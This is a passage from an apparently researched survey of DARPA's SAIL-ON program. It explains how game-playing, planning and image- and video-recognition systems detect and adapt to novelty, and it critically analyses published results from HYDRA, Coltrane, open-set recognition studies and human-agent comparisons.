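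For loaded dice, the agent has to estimate probabilities, starting from a prior, which is what it assumes before seeing any evidence. The prior is a Dirichlet distribution, so the agent can update it by counting rolls. Suppose the prior weighs as much as 60 rolls of a fair die, ten for each face, and the agent then observes 60 real rolls, 20 of them ones. Its estimate for rolling a one rises from 0.17 to (10 + 20)/(60 + 60) = 0.25. Further rolls would bring the estimate closer to the true probability.

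Each evaluation trial consisted of 100 games against three copies of a simple baseline agent. The evaluators sorted the novelties into new classes (here, kinds of property or action), new attributes (such as rents or mortgage rates) and new representations (properties in other places or color groups). The detection figures correspond to the CDT score.

| Novelty | Detected: agent | Detected: best rival | Games won: agent | Games won: best rival |
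| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 76.5% | 63.6% |
| Class, easy | 40% | 20% | 71.1% | 58.4% |
| Class, medium | 46.7% | 20% | 64.9% | 61.9% |
| Class, hard | 48% | 24% | 28.9% | 43.2% |
| Attribute, easy | 90.3% | 80% | 70.5% | 62.3% |
| Attribute, medium | 90% | 90% | 94.4% | 68.5% |
| Attribute, hard | 75% | 20% | 61.5% | 46.2% |
| Representation, easy | 52% | 3.3% | 75.0% | 58.4% |
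| Representation, medium | 32% | 13.3% | 78.1% | 50.9% |
| Representation, hard | 32% | 20% | 81.6% | 67.7% |

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues label the last two columns "win rate" but once call an entry NRP, the ratio of an agent's win rate to the baseline's earlier win rate. The entries are probably plain win rates. A baseline agent can expect to win about a quarter of its games against three copies of itself, so an agent that wins three quarters would have an NRP of about 3. The paper doesn't give the number of trials, but each row of the table probably had about 30, since 90.32% (the unrounded figure for easy attribute novelties) is 28 out of 31 and 3.33% is 1 out of 30. With so few trials, the gap between 32% and 20% in the last row could easily be chance.

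The agent detected medium and hard representation novelties in only a third of trials, yet it won about 80% of its games, slightly more than before the change. The formula probably explains this, because when a property moves, the agent can use the new position to recalculate who is likely to land there, whether or not it has detected the change.

The agent detected twice as many hard class novelties as its best rival but lost far more games. Its win rate was 28.9%, barely above the 25% expected of one of four equally strong players. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues don't analyze this loss, but a plausible cause is that the formula has no term for a kind of property or action that doesn't exist in ordinary Monopoly, so the agent can detect one but can't include it in its calculations.

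This agent is strong almost entirely because of knowledge that people wrote down about Monopoly, none of which would help in Angry Birds: the four terms, the cash rules, fixed rules for trading and the list of values that may change.

### Searching for the edit that fits

HYDRA, from the Palo Alto Research Center and Ben-Gurion University, separates its general machinery from its knowledge of each domain. Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023), in *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds*, used it in three domains. CartPole++ is a version of the pole-balancing task in which the cart can move in four directions. Science Birds is a research version of Angry Birds. In PogoStick, set in the Minecraft-like world PolyCraft, the agent gathers materials, trades with other characters and crafts a pogo stick.

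A HYDRA agent's designers write its world model in PDDL+, a language for planning problems. The model defines the preconditions and effects of the agent's actions and of things that happen without the agent. A bird's flight, for example, is a process that unfolds over time, and its collision with a block is an event. The model also contains assumptions about things the agent cannot observe, such as the strength of gravity or how much damage a pig can take. A planner uses this model to search for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

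Once the agent has carried out a plan, HYDRA simulates the same plan in its model and compares the predicted states with the observed ones. It condenses the difference into an inconsistency score:

C = (1/n) Σ γⁱ ‖observed stateᵢ − predicted stateᵢ‖

Here n is the number of states, the bars stand for the distance between two states, and γ, which is between 0 and 1, makes later states count for less. Without it, small errors that build up over time would dominate the score. A perfect model in a noiseless world scores 0.

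If C rises above a threshold, HYDRA looks for a repair. Its designers have listed which numbers in the model it may edit and the step size for each. HYDRA tries an edit, simulates the old plan again with the edited model and recalculates C. It then builds on the most promising candidates, favoring repairs that need few edits, and stops when C falls below the threshold. In one test the team raised the mass of the cart in CartPole++ from 1 to 10, with a step size of 1 for edits to the mass. HYDRA found a repair that added 9 to the mass and changed nothing else, which brought C down to 0.0068, below the threshold of 0.009. The general search took 19 seconds, while a restricted version that can edit only one number at a time took 1.34 seconds on average.

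Mohan and colleagues compared HYDRA with three other agents on this novelty, in ten trials of 30 episodes each, with the change introduced after the seventh episode. One was the same planner without repair. The other two used a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns by trial and error how much reward each action leads to, and only one of them kept learning after the change. When the change came, both planners fell to about 40% of the full score and both DQNs to about 20%. HYDRA returned to nearly 100% in as few as six episodes, while the DQN that kept learning needed 300 episodes to reach about 40%.

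The comparison favors HYDRA because its designers had included the cart's mass in the list of numbers it may edit. HYDRA had to find which of a few known quantities had changed, while the DQN had no such list. The team also chose novelties it expected the method to handle. These experiments therefore show how fast repair can be when the change is on the list, but they provide little evidence of how often it will be.

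Other changes to CartPole++ show the loop at work in more varied conditions:

- When the team doubled the force of a push, the score dropped by 80 to 90%. HYDRA estimated the new force at 20 or 21 newtons (the true value was 20) and recovered within a couple of episodes.
- When the force quadrupled, the evidence from a single episode sometimes led to a wrong repair, which HYDRA corrected after more episodes.
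- Raising gravity from 9.8 to 20 m/s² caused no significant drop, and HYDRA attempted no repair. Boult and colleagues had found something similar with their one-step planner. At 40 m/s² HYDRA made one repair attempt in 30% of the trials. At 80 m/s² nobody could have balanced the pole, and HYDRA kept looking for a repair that did not exist.

In that last case, where the agent cannot find a good model, the loop gives it no way to tell whether its search has failed or the task has become impossible. A human operator would want to know which.

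Science Birds is much harder to model, and the agent sometimes failed a level even without novelty. The team therefore replaced the general distance with a cruder score, which adds 50 for every pig whose fate differs from the prediction and also counts the difference in the height a bird reaches. One wrong prediction about a pig is enough to exceed the threshold of 10, but HYDRA reports novelty only after more than three episodes in a row exceed it. When the team increased gravity, birds began to fall short of their targets. HYDRA adjusted its value for gravity and recovered by the 28th of 30 episodes, though recovery time varied a lot across the five trials.

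In PogoStick, the rule change made the task easier, as trees yielded two, three or five times as many logs as before. HYDRA updated its model after one episode and planned shorter routes to the pogo stick, which raised the average score from about 10,000 points to 15,000. HYDRA can detect improvements as well as setbacks because it measures how far observations differ from its predictions. A system that monitored only for falling scores would not have been prompted to update its model.

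An agent can fix some failures by reordering its tasks, without changing its model. In one Science Birds level, hitting the lower pig first makes a platform collapse, and the rubble then shields the other pig. HYDRA responds by moving the first task on its list to the end and trying again. This raised its win rate from zero to about half. It still lost often because the remaining shot is difficult and it has only two birds.

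HYDRA also has a monitor that learns what reward to expect from each shot and reports surprising rewards. How well it worked depended on the novelty. Mohan and colleagues measured it by AUC, the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen changed situation a higher score than a normal one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.91 when gravity stopped affecting the birds and 0.86 when a magician turned objects into pigs. It was between 0.53 and 0.55 for a new styrofoam block, a blue bird that splits into five and a storm that pushes birds. Monitoring reward alone would have missed most of the changes that had little effect on the score.

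HYDRA needs less domain-specific code than the Monopoly agent, but its designers still write the PDDL+ model, the tasks and their priorities, hints that guide the planner, the rules for declaring novelty, the thresholds and the list of editable numbers in advance. In Science Birds, this list contains only gravity, the birds' speed and the pigs' health, so it does not cover the storm. HYDRA can change these numbers but cannot add an action, a process or a precondition, although the team was working on adding that ability.

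It also assumes that only one thing changes in a trial. Mohan and colleagues borrow the justification from the diagnosis of machine faults, where two independent faults rarely occur together. The assumption is reasonable for worn-out wheels but less so for the adversaries DARPA had in mind, who can change several things at once to make diagnosis harder.

### Treating the rules as a program

Coltrane, from the company Charles River Analytics, can consider a wider range of changes because it represents the rules of a game as probabilistic programs. A probabilistic program makes random choices, so each run produces one possible outcome. A program for a die, for example, picks a number from 1 to 6. Inference works backward from observed outcomes to the programs that could have produced them.

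In the 2022 version, Coltrane arranges these programs in layers. The bottom layer contains individual rolls. The next contains the distribution that generates the rolls, and the one above that contains the type of die, such as one whose faces are small whole numbers. The top layer is a generator that can produce other types, including dice with instructions on their faces. Coltrane revises the lowest layer it can, given the evidence. A roll of 8 immediately rules out any hypothesis with a maximum of 6. A face that sends the player to Boardwalk also rules out the normal type of die.

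A loaded die takes longer to detect, because a fair die could produce the same rolls. In the earlier example of 20 ones in 60 rolls, a fair die would give 10 ones on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.9, so the result is about 3.5 standard deviations above average. Coltrane uses statistical tests of this kind to reject a hypothesis. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update beliefs, compares hypotheses that someone has already stated, so it can't show that all of them are wrong.

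When its current hypotheses fail, Coltrane writes new ones, as in the example of the Boardwalk rent. There are infinitely many possible programs, so it searches in small steps and prefers the smallest change that explains the evidence. In Monopoly, the hardest event to explain is a player landing on an unexpected square. The evaluators might have added, removed or swapped squares, and Coltrane sometimes keeps thousands of hypothetical boards until further moves narrow them down. The preference for small changes also reflects Loyall and colleagues' expectation that novelty in a familiar domain will usually be a modest modification of it. That assumption fits tests with edited games better than the real world.

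Coltrane chooses its moves by Monte Carlo tree search. It repeatedly picks a promising branch in a tree of possible moves and replies, adds a move, plays on with a simple policy, and uses the outcome to update its estimate for every move that led there. Over many repetitions, it examines good moves in much more detail than bad ones. Random play over a whole game of Monopoly is a poor guide to the quality of an early move, so Coltrane stops each simulation after 100 game actions, or about 10 to 20 turns, and looks up each player's expected cash flow in a table. It recalculates the table whenever a property changes hands or its model of the rules changes. Its rules of thumb, such as keeping a cash reserve, use the same model, so they adapt too.

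Gopalakrishnan and colleagues had judged that they could not search enough within the time limit, but Coltrane played 100 games in one to two hours on a laptop. It still won a smaller share of its games before any novelty, 50% in its independent evaluation compared with 76.5% for the one-move agent in that agent's own evaluation, although the conditions may have differed.

The team first tested Coltrane on 11 Monopoly novelties that the team had devised. Coltrane played 100 games on each with detection on and 100 with it off, which isolates the effect of adapting. It won 545 of 1,100 games with detection and 484 without, a difference that would arise by chance about once in a hundred cases. But 43 of the 61 additional wins came from two novelties. In one, the red properties cost a quarter of their usual price and charged ten times the rent. In the other, Boardwalk took up ten squares. The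 differences on the remaining nine were too small to distinguish from luck, and on three of them Coltrane won fewer games with detection on. Much of this is because some changes to Monopoly, such as a higher tax, give even a perfectly informed player little to do differently. Coltrane also never detected that cards charging for repairs had become more expensive, and it needed 25 games to identify a loaded die, compared with two to four for most other changes.

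In the independent evaluation, with novelties unknown to the team, Coltrane played about 120 trials of 20 games in each of two domains. In Monopoly it noticed the novelty in 66% of the changed games, and when it noticed one, it usually did so within the first game. Its win rate was 50.0% before the change and 51.8% after, about three times that of each opponent. This suggests full recovery, though some of the stability may come from novelties that made no difference to the game, since the evaluators did not also run Coltrane with detection off.

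Coltrane did worse in PolyCraft, where it detected 64% of the novelties and completed the pogo stick in only 34% of the changed games. The team's own tests, on eight novelties it had devised, indicate why. Coltrane detected all eight, and with new axes, altered recipes or extra logs it scored about as well as in the normal game, where it averaged 173,000 points. It scored zero when wooden fences surrounded the trees, because its movement command relied on teleporting to the tree. It also scored zero when the blocks of the outer wall changed to another material, which had no bearing on the task, apparently because the planner ran out of time forming hypotheses about so many unfamiliar objects and planning around them. Replacing some oak trees with jungle trees, which were meant to make rubber easier to obtain, cut the score to 62,000.

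An agent that investigates every surprise can therefore do worse than one that ignores them. The new wall would not have affected a planner that carried on with its plan. An agent needs a way to judge whether a mismatch matters for its task before trying to explain it, and in 2022 Coltrane evidently lacked one that could handle hundreds of irrelevant blocks.

This version also relied on its designers' knowledge. They built the layers for dice, cards, prices, colors and the board, chose which groups of properties could change together, and wrote the strategic rules of thumb and the recipes that guide planning in PolyCraft. *Coltrane* (Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system that needs less of this preparation. It makes small changes to a description of the domain written in an ordinary programming language, so a designer doesn't have to list the prices that might change.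 If a line of code doubles the rent on a complete color group, the system could try tripling the rent or deleting the condition. The team states that the system uses only natural descriptions of the domain, with no domain-specific anticipation of the novelty, and that in a formal external evaluation it restored performance to earlier levels and sometimes exceeded them. According to Holder and colleagues, it was demonstrated on Monopoly and VizDoom, a research environment based on the shooting game Doom.

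Somebody still has to write the program for the normal game, and how they write it determines which changes are small. Tripling all the rents can take a single edit if the code stores them in one table, but it takes dozens if each property has its own line. A search that prefers small changes would rate the rent increase as much less likely in the second case.

### Learning the step that failed

A system that repairs its model can fail when none of the edits available to it describe the change. An architecture by Goel, Scheutz and colleagues (2024) can also learn new behavior. As Holder and colleagues summarize it, the architecture combines symbolic planning, computer vision, reinforcement learning and counterfactual reasoning, which is working out how things would have gone under different circumstances. It operates in PolyCraft, where a violation of the planner's expectations triggers both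 detection and adaptation.

The planning half resembles HYDRA's. *RAPid-Learn* (2022), an earlier system by Goel and others, starts with a finite set of known entities, statements that can be true or false of them, and operators. Each operator has preconditions that must hold before the agent uses it and effects that should hold afterward. For "chop tree", the precondition might be that the agent is next to a tree, and the effect that it has logs. A plan is an ordered list of operators that leads from the current state to a goal.

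Suppose a fence now surrounds the trees, as in the test that Coltrane failed. The agent can't reach a tree, so it can't carry out the next operator, "chop tree", and the plan fails. That operator's preconditions describe the state that the agent has to reach, so that state can serve as the goal for reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions until some sequence, such as breaking a piece of the fence, gets it next to a tree. It can then continue the original plan.

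This limits slow trial-and-error learning to a single step. The DQN agent compared with HYDRA had to relearn the whole task of balancing a pole, while an agent of this type keeps its recipes and its knowledge of how to trade, and practices only getting past a fence. It can also adapt to changes that aren't covered by a preset list of editable numbers. Trial and error still takes time, even on a small problem, and it works only if a solution is within the agent's reach. If the missing step needs a long and unlikely sequence of actions, the trial may end before the agent finds it.

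Holder and colleagues report that extensive tests in PolyCraft showed the strengths of the approach, but they give no success rates to compare with Coltrane's 34%. Mohan and colleagues point out that *RAPid-Learn* worked only in discrete worlds where the same action always has the same result, and only on novelties that the agent could observe directly. A fence meets those conditions, but loaded dice and a slightly heavier cart do not.

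The hand-written knowledge consists of the entities, statements and operators, and it matters most when the agent fails. Clear preconditions give the learner a clear target. If the designers left out a precondition, the agent can reach what looks like the right state and fail again at the next step.

Learned behavior is also harder to inspect than an edited model. An engineer can read in HYDRA's repair that the cart's mass went up by 9 and weigh the cart to check, but a learned policy for getting past the fence has no such number to check.

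## How image and activity recognizers dealt with unknown classes

The planning agents could make a move and compare the result with their models' predictions, but an image classifier gets no later result that would reveal a wrong label. It assigns every picture to one of the classes it learned in training, even if the picture shows something else.

Dietterich (2024), in *AI in Open Worlds*, describes a classifier that his group at Oregon State University built to identify insects from streams. The mix of species indicates which pollutants have been in the water. Entomologists collected 100 specimens of each of 54 types, and the classifier was about 90% accurate on them. But the United States has some 1,200 species of freshwater insects, and a net also brings up leaves and trash. The classifier would have assigned each thing in the net to one of its 54 types. In 2011 the group estimated how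 well it could separate new classes from known ones and got an equal error rate of 20%, meaning that a setting that missed a fifth of the new things would also reject a fifth of the familiar insects. Dietterich considered the classifier unusable until somebody solved this problem.

### Scoring familiarity

Open-set recognition adds one more possible answer, "unknown", to the classes a system has learned. The usual method works with the numbers a neural network computes just before it answers. The second-to-last layer turns the image into a list of features z₁, z₂ and so on, often several hundred of them, each of which responds to some learned pattern. For each known class k, the last layer adds up the features with learned weights w, and the total is the class's logit:

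ℓₖ = Σⱼ wⱼₖ zⱼ

A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

pₖ = exp(ℓₖ) / Σₘ exp(ℓₘ)

To detect unknown classes, engineers choose a score that tends to be high for known classes, such as the largest probability or logit, and the system answers "unknown" when the score falls below a threshold. Engineers have no examples of the unknown classes to tune the threshold on, but they can run the system on new images of known classes and set the threshold so that it rejects, say, 10% of them. They can only guess how many images of unknown classes the system will miss.

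Suppose the largest logit averages 10 for known classes and 8 for new ones, and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 in each case. The system receives 900 images of known classes and 100 of new ones.

| Threshold | New images caught | New images missed | Known images rejected | Share of rejections that are really new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 16 | 84 | 20 | 44% |
| 8 | 50 | 50 | 143 | 26% |
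| 10 | 84 | 16 | 450 | 16% |

If a delivery robot stopped at every rejection, it would hardly move at a threshold of 10, and at 6 it would treat most unfamiliar objects as familiar. The tradeoff gets worse when unfamiliar objects are rare. If only 10 of 1,000 images are of unknown classes, a threshold of 8 catches 5 of them and produces 157 false alarms, so only 3% of the alarms would be correct.

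The AUC, which Mohan and colleagues used to judge HYDRA's reward monitor, measures performance across all thresholds. In this example it is 0.76, well above the 0.5 expected from pure guessing.

### Uncertain is not unknown

Bendale and Boult's *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) tested rejecting images whose largest class probability was low, since a network that spreads its probability over several classes seems to be unsure. This helped somewhat, but it did not deal with "fooling images", which a network labels with high confidence although they don't show the object at all. *Learning and the Unknown* (2019), by Boult and other co-authors, made the general objection that "uncertain is not unknown", since an unknown input need not make a learning system uncertain.

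The arithmetic of softmax shows why. Suppose the delivery robot's camera distinguishes pedestrians, bicycles and cars. A person pushing a bicycle might produce logits of 8, 8 and 1, which softmax turns into 50% pedestrian and 50% bicycle. A market stall might produce 4, 0 and −1, which becomes 98% pedestrian. A rule that rejects anything below 80% as unknown would therefore reject the person and bicycle, which are both familiar, and accept the stall, which the robot has never encountered, as a pedestrian.

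This happens because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 100 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they don't reflect the overall amount of evidence. A threshold of 6 on the largest logit would get both cases right.

Logits don't solve the problem, though, because a new class that resembles a known one can also produce a high logit. Lang and colleagues call this the "familiarity trap" in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024). Boult and his co-authors also reject an older remedy, training the classifier on an extra "garbage" class of irrelevant images. Such a class can only reflect the kinds of images its designers thought to collect.

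### The familiarity hypothesis

Statisticians have long detected novelty by looking for outliers, data points that lie far from all the others. If a botanist has measured only irises with long petals, one with very short petals stands out. This method works badly on a neural network's features. Dietterich reports a comparison from *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection* (2022), a study by Garrepalli that CAML helped to fund. It used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, with 80 known classes and 20 new ones. Two standard outlier detectors had AUCs of 0.51 and 0.44, which is no better than guessing. Using the classifier's largest probability as the score gave an AUC of 0.67, and using its largest logit gave 0.72.

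In 2022 Dietterich and Guyer proposed an explanation, the familiarity hypothesis. A network learns features that help it tell the known classes apart. A new object activates fewer of these features, which lowers its logits, and the detector measures that drop. For example, a classifier that has never encountered elephants would reject one because the elephant's head doesn't activate the features that a known animal's head would. The trunk and tusks don't contribute to the rejection, since the network has no features for them.

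Several experiments support this. The two researchers trained a network on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a simpler dataset than CIFAR-100, and counted how many features exceeded a fixed level for each image. The average was about 10 for images of known classes and about 6 for images of new classes. Most of the new images also lay near the center of the feature space, with the known classes farther out around them, which explains why searching for outliers fails.

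They then checked whether the missing activity came from the object or its background. They blurred only the main object in pictures from another dataset, so any feature whose activity changed had to depend on the object. Across 857 pictures of new classes, nearly all the variation in the detection score came from features that respond to a known object and count in favor of its class. Dietterich reports similar results for vision transformers, a newer type of network.

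The hypothesis also predicts that hiding a familiar object will make it look new. When the researchers blurred the known objects, the AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.54. Training on additional classes should also help, because the network then learns more features. On CIFAR-100, training on 80 extra classes alongside the 10 known ones raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.89. That gain alone is weaker evidence, since richer features could help any detector, but a distance-based method gained little from the same training and reached only 0.59.

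If the hypothesis is right, these detectors should fail in predictable ways. An elephant with wings would still count as an elephant, because the classifier ignores the wings. If a picture contains both a familiar object and a new one, the familiar one keeps the score high and the new one goes undetected. A known object behind a fence may set off a false alarm. An adversary could exploit the same weakness by placing something familiar next to an object to hide it. Dietterich concludes that detecting novelty itself would require measuring distances or modeling which features normally occur together, and both have worked badly with deep networks so far.

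### Tests on images and videos

For SAIL-ON's image domain, three universities selected 335 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Huang, Prijatelj and colleagues (2022) used this set, with 293 known classes and 42 unknown ones, in *Measuring Human Perception to Improve Open Set Recognition*. Because people are better than any algorithm at judging that an object doesn't belong to a task, they tried to transfer some of that ability to algorithms by timing people.

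Researchers had online workers look at five pictures of one class and then search a second row for the first picture of the same class. They collected more than 200,000 reaction times, on the theory that a slow response means a picture is easy to confuse with others. They then trained a network with five exits at different depths, so that easy images can leave early and hard ones pass through more layers. During training, a penalty pushed the network to take longer on the images that had taken people longer. This raised accuracy on known test images by 9.8% and on unknown ones by 33.2%, and the network outperformed ten earlier methods on several measures.

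All the timings came from pictures of known classes. Huang and colleagues reasoned that a model with a better grasp of known classes should also be better at judging unknown ones, which fits the familiarity hypothesis well. The published gains don't show how well the network would do on unknown classes much closer to the known ones, because the team chose the 42 unknown classes at random.

Videos are harder. *Human Activity Recognition in an Open World* (Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues, 2022), which DARPA helped fund, presents a test built from Kinetics, a series of video collections that added more human activities with each release. A recognizer starts with 409 activities, and each of ten rounds adds between 14 and 46 more, for a total of 718. In every round it first labels the videos without help, answering "unknown" where appropriate. It then receives the true labels for all, half or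 none of the round's training videos. If it gets half, it can choose which labels to receive first.

The team tried two kinds of recognizer on top of existing video networks. One rejected a video as unknown if its highest class probability fell below a threshold, set to allow a 10% error on known activities. The other also grouped the rejected videos into clusters as candidates for new activities. The first was better at detecting unknown activities, though Prijatelj and colleagues write that its performance "leaves much to be desired".

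When given all the labels, the second kind of recognizer classified almost every video as known. Its accuracy still looked good because most videos showed known activities. In the sixth round, for example, the test set contained 4,892 videos of known activities and 163 of new ones, so a detector that never reported anything new would be right 97% of the time. With no labels, the same recognizer reacted to new activities faster than any other, possibly because it tended to classify videos as unknown.

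Its clusters rarely matched the real activities. On a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect agreement), most scores were below 0.1 and none reached 0.4. The scores show how little a plain threshold achieves on realistic video, but they don't measure SAIL-ON's own agents, because these recognizers were simple baselines for later researchers to beat.

The recognizers also got worse at their ordinary task from round to round, even when they were given every label. The team had frozen the video networks after training them on the first 400 or so activities, so the networks' features didn't capture what distinguished the later ones, and labels couldn't add the missing features. In a separate test, rotating the videos or inverting their colors also reduced accuracy, although the activities stayed the same. If someone knocks a camera over, a detector may keep reporting new activities when only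 the angle has changed.

### What happens after detection

When a recognizer rejects an input, the user learns only that it fits none of the known classes. In *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels*, Jafarzadeh, Dhamija and colleagues (2020) describe what a system must do to learn new classes from rejected images: store them until it has enough, group similar ones, check whether each group is good enough to learn from, and learn the new classes without forgetting the old ones. They built systems that do this without human labels by treating each group as a provisional class. In tests on ImageNet, the systems that checked the quality of their groups did significantly better than simple combinations of standard components.

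Looking at more images can't settle some questions about classes. Kinetics once had a single class called "brushing hair", but its publishers later moved some of those videos to a new class, "combing hair", to separate the use of a comb from the use of a brush. Whether these are one activity or two depends on what the labels are for, so a system that groups videos by appearance could reasonably produce either answer. As Holder and colleagues note, an image recognizer has to request labels for new images, so the quick adaptation SAIL-ON wanted depends here on someone being available to provide them.

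### How reliable detection is now

Out-of-distribution detection is the broader task of recognizing inputs that differ from the training data in any way, including new classes. Safety researchers often propose it as a safeguard, because a system that detects an unfamiliar situation could stop or ask for help. It is too unreliable to be the only safeguard, judging by the evidence from image recognition.

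Dietterich gives AUCs of 0.73 to 0.91 for the largest logit. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, as in the example above, a detector at the top of that range would have to reject about 40% of familiar images to catch 95% of new ones, and a detector at the bottom would have to reject 78%. Such a detector can still help pick out images for a person to check first, but it can't guarantee that the images it accepts are familiar.

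Averages also hide differences between classes. In 2025 *GHOST*, from Boult's group, showed that the performance of open-set methods can vary dramatically from one known class to another. Its method describes the features of each class separately and rescales the logits to reduce the influence of overall feature size. A good overall AUC would be of little use to someone using a medical classifier if detection failed for the disease that mattered to them.

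Most of these figures come from networks that had learned little beyond the known classes. Foundation models train on very large and varied data and have much richer features, which Dietterich expects to improve detection. His example is the Onewheel, a motorized board with a single wheel. It might still be new to such a model, but the model should have the features to represent it and tell it apart from known vehicles. AUCs on these tests would therefore probably be higher today. Part of that improvement would be misleading, however, because the training data of a model trained on much of the internet would already include most of the classes that these tests hold back as "new". To measure how the model handles real novelty, researchers would need things that did not exist or that nobody had photographed when the model was trained.

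The method does not carry over directly to large language models because they have no list of known classes. Their logits are scores for possible next tokens (words or parts of words), and even very unusual text consists of tokens from the model's vocabulary. A low top probability may mean that the subject is unfamiliar, or only that many continuations are plausible, as after "My favorite color is". The top probability can also be high when the model gives a false answer about a person who doesn't exist, if the question has a familiar form. Boult's distinction between uncertain and unknown therefore matters at least as much for text as for images.

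The situation can also be new when the text is familiar. Suppose a company uses a language model to handle its invoices, and a fraudster sends an email with new bank details. Every sentence in the email resembles thousands in the training data, so a detector that measures familiarity is unlikely to reject it.

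## What the SAIL-ON evaluations found

DARPA ran three major evaluations during SAIL-ON, each with more types of novelty and more domains than the one before. Holder and colleagues published lessons from the evaluations but no program-wide scores, so readers cannot tell how much the agents improved from one to the next. Their main lesson was that agents often recovered from a change without detecting it accurately or describing it correctly. Results published by individual teams mostly support this. People adapted much better than the agents that took the same test.

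### People and agents on the same puzzles

One of the evaluation teams, from the Australian National University, gave the same physics puzzles to people and to agents. The team built the puzzles for *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) in Science Birds. They designed one novelty for each of SAIL-ON's eight types and combined each with five kinds of puzzle, in which the player has to hit a target with one force or several, or make an object roll, fall or slide. In all 40 combinations, the normal solution no longer works, and the player has to deal with the novelty to solve the puzzle.

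The 47 human volunteers, aged 20 to 35, had played Angry Birds occasionally or never. Each played ten trials of one to four normal puzzles followed by four changed ones, and said after every puzzle whether they had noticed a novelty. The agents played 40 trials of each combination, with up to 40 normal puzzles followed by 40 changed ones.

The table gives the percentage of changed puzzles solved late in the trial, counting the last two for people and the last 20 for agents. Three columns show versions of the DQN, the trial-and-error learner also compared with HYDRA. One version stopped learning before the trial, one kept learning after the change, and one used NAPPING, a component for adapting quickly. Datalab, from an annual Angry Birds contest for AI agents, is a program with six hand-written strategies.

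| Novelty | People | DQN with NAPPING | DQN, still learning | DQN, frozen | Datalab |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pigs or blocks in a new color | 95 | 79 | 66 | 65 | 37 |
| A fan that blows objects sideways | 85 | 73 | 21 | 6 | 5 |
| A stronger updraft | 78 | 56 | 13 | 7 | 3 |
| Magnetic wooden balls | 69 | 75 | 24 | 10 | 10 |
| Slingshot on the right, not the left | 97 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
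| Gravity pulls upward | 92 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The updraft becomes a downdraft | 78 | 45 | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| A storm after the first bird | 76 | 21 | 21 | 27 | 13 |
| Average | 84 | 44 | 19 | 15 | 10 |

The test favored the agents in two ways. They had ten times as many changed puzzles to practice on as people did, and the evaluators told the learning agents when the puzzles changed, while people had to notice it themselves. The DQN with NAPPING did better than people on the magnetic balls, but only with this extra practice. But people had a lifetime of experience with fans, magnets and falling objects, and the question after every puzzle was a cue to expect something new.

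The zeros for the moved slingshot come from the planner that Gamage and colleagues gave the agents, which calculates how to launch a bird at a chosen target under normal conditions. The agents with NAPPING could learn to choose different targets, but they couldn't correct the planner. For people this was the easiest novelty, since they only had to shoot in the other direction.

People also noticed the novelty in 96% of trials, usually in the first changed puzzle. Datalab, the best of the agents that had to detect changes, noticed it in 45% and took about eight puzzles. This comparison is less informative, because the agents' detectors monitored only how often they solved puzzles, while a person can see a change such as a pig turning pink. Gamage and colleagues didn't test HYDRA or Coltrane, so their results don't show the best that SAIL-ON's agents could do.

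### From games to air strikes

The Naval Information Warfare Center Pacific, a US Navy research center in San Diego, developed SAIL-ON's military task with partners. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple version in which an AI agent controls a fighter jet that has to destroy an ammunition store while evading two missile launchers. The agent scores 1 for destroying the store, 0.5 for aborting the mission and 0 for failing.

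Chadwick and colleagues' central example of a novelty is a launcher whose missiles suddenly fly farther, with a typical range of 50, 55 or 60 kilometers in the easy, medium and hard versions. An ordinary agent doesn't recognize the change and keeps sending aircraft, which the missiles destroy. Other novelties include a launcher that turns out to be a decoy, an embassy near the target and a sensor that sends false data. The researchers ruled out changes to the agent's own goal because they would defeat the purpose of the experiment.

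*Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World* (Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2024) reports how HYDRA did on a more complicated mission. F-35 jets had to destroy a radar station without losing an aircraft to a missile launcher, in an area that also held other radars, a command post and a chemical store. Each campaign had 20 battles, and the novelty arrived in a randomly chosen one.

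In the games, HYDRA could compare each predicted state with the observed one, but in the air battles several aircraft act at once and events don't follow fixed time steps. The team therefore compared only the predicted and observed situations at the end of each battle. HYDRA then repaired its model before the next battle. It could edit the model's areas of bad weather, no-fly zones, the range of each launcher, the toughness of enemy targets and whether a protected site was dangerously close to a target.

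In the more detailed of two simulators, HYDRA had the following results. All figures are percentages.

| Novelty | Detected | False alarms | Targets destroyed before | Targets destroyed after | Aircraft surviving after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protected site near the target | 100 | 0 | 100 | 5 | 100 |
| Longer missile range | 100 | 22 | 78 | 9 | 64 |
| Tougher target | 100 | 17 | 83 | 64 | 93 |
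| Severe weather | 94 | 0 | 100 | 71 | 100 |

The baseline agent destroyed no targets after any of these changes. The 5% in the first row is a good result because the only acceptable response to a protected site next to the target was to abort. After the change, the baseline hit the protected site in every battle, while HYDRA hit it in 5% of them.

HYDRA had the most trouble with the longer missile range. It always detected the change but destroyed few targets afterward. In the simpler, less random simulator, it destroyed the target every time after the same kind of change, although only half of the aircraft survived. Chao and colleagues explain that chance can make the repair method fail. Sometimes the missiles bring down one aircraft while the other gets through and destroys the target. None of HYDRA's edits can account for that outcome, so the inconsistency score stays high.

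The false alarms also seem to have hurt HYDRA's performance. Before the range changed, HYDRA failed to destroy the target in 22% of battles, which is exactly its false alarm rate, and the two rates also matched for the tougher target. The baseline destroyed every target in those battles. Chao and colleagues describe the baseline in one place as HYDRA without detection and repair. If that is right, HYDRA probably failed to destroy these targets because it adapted to changes that hadn't happened. Elsewhere they describe the baseline as the simulator's own planner, in which case HYDRA's plans may simply have been worse.

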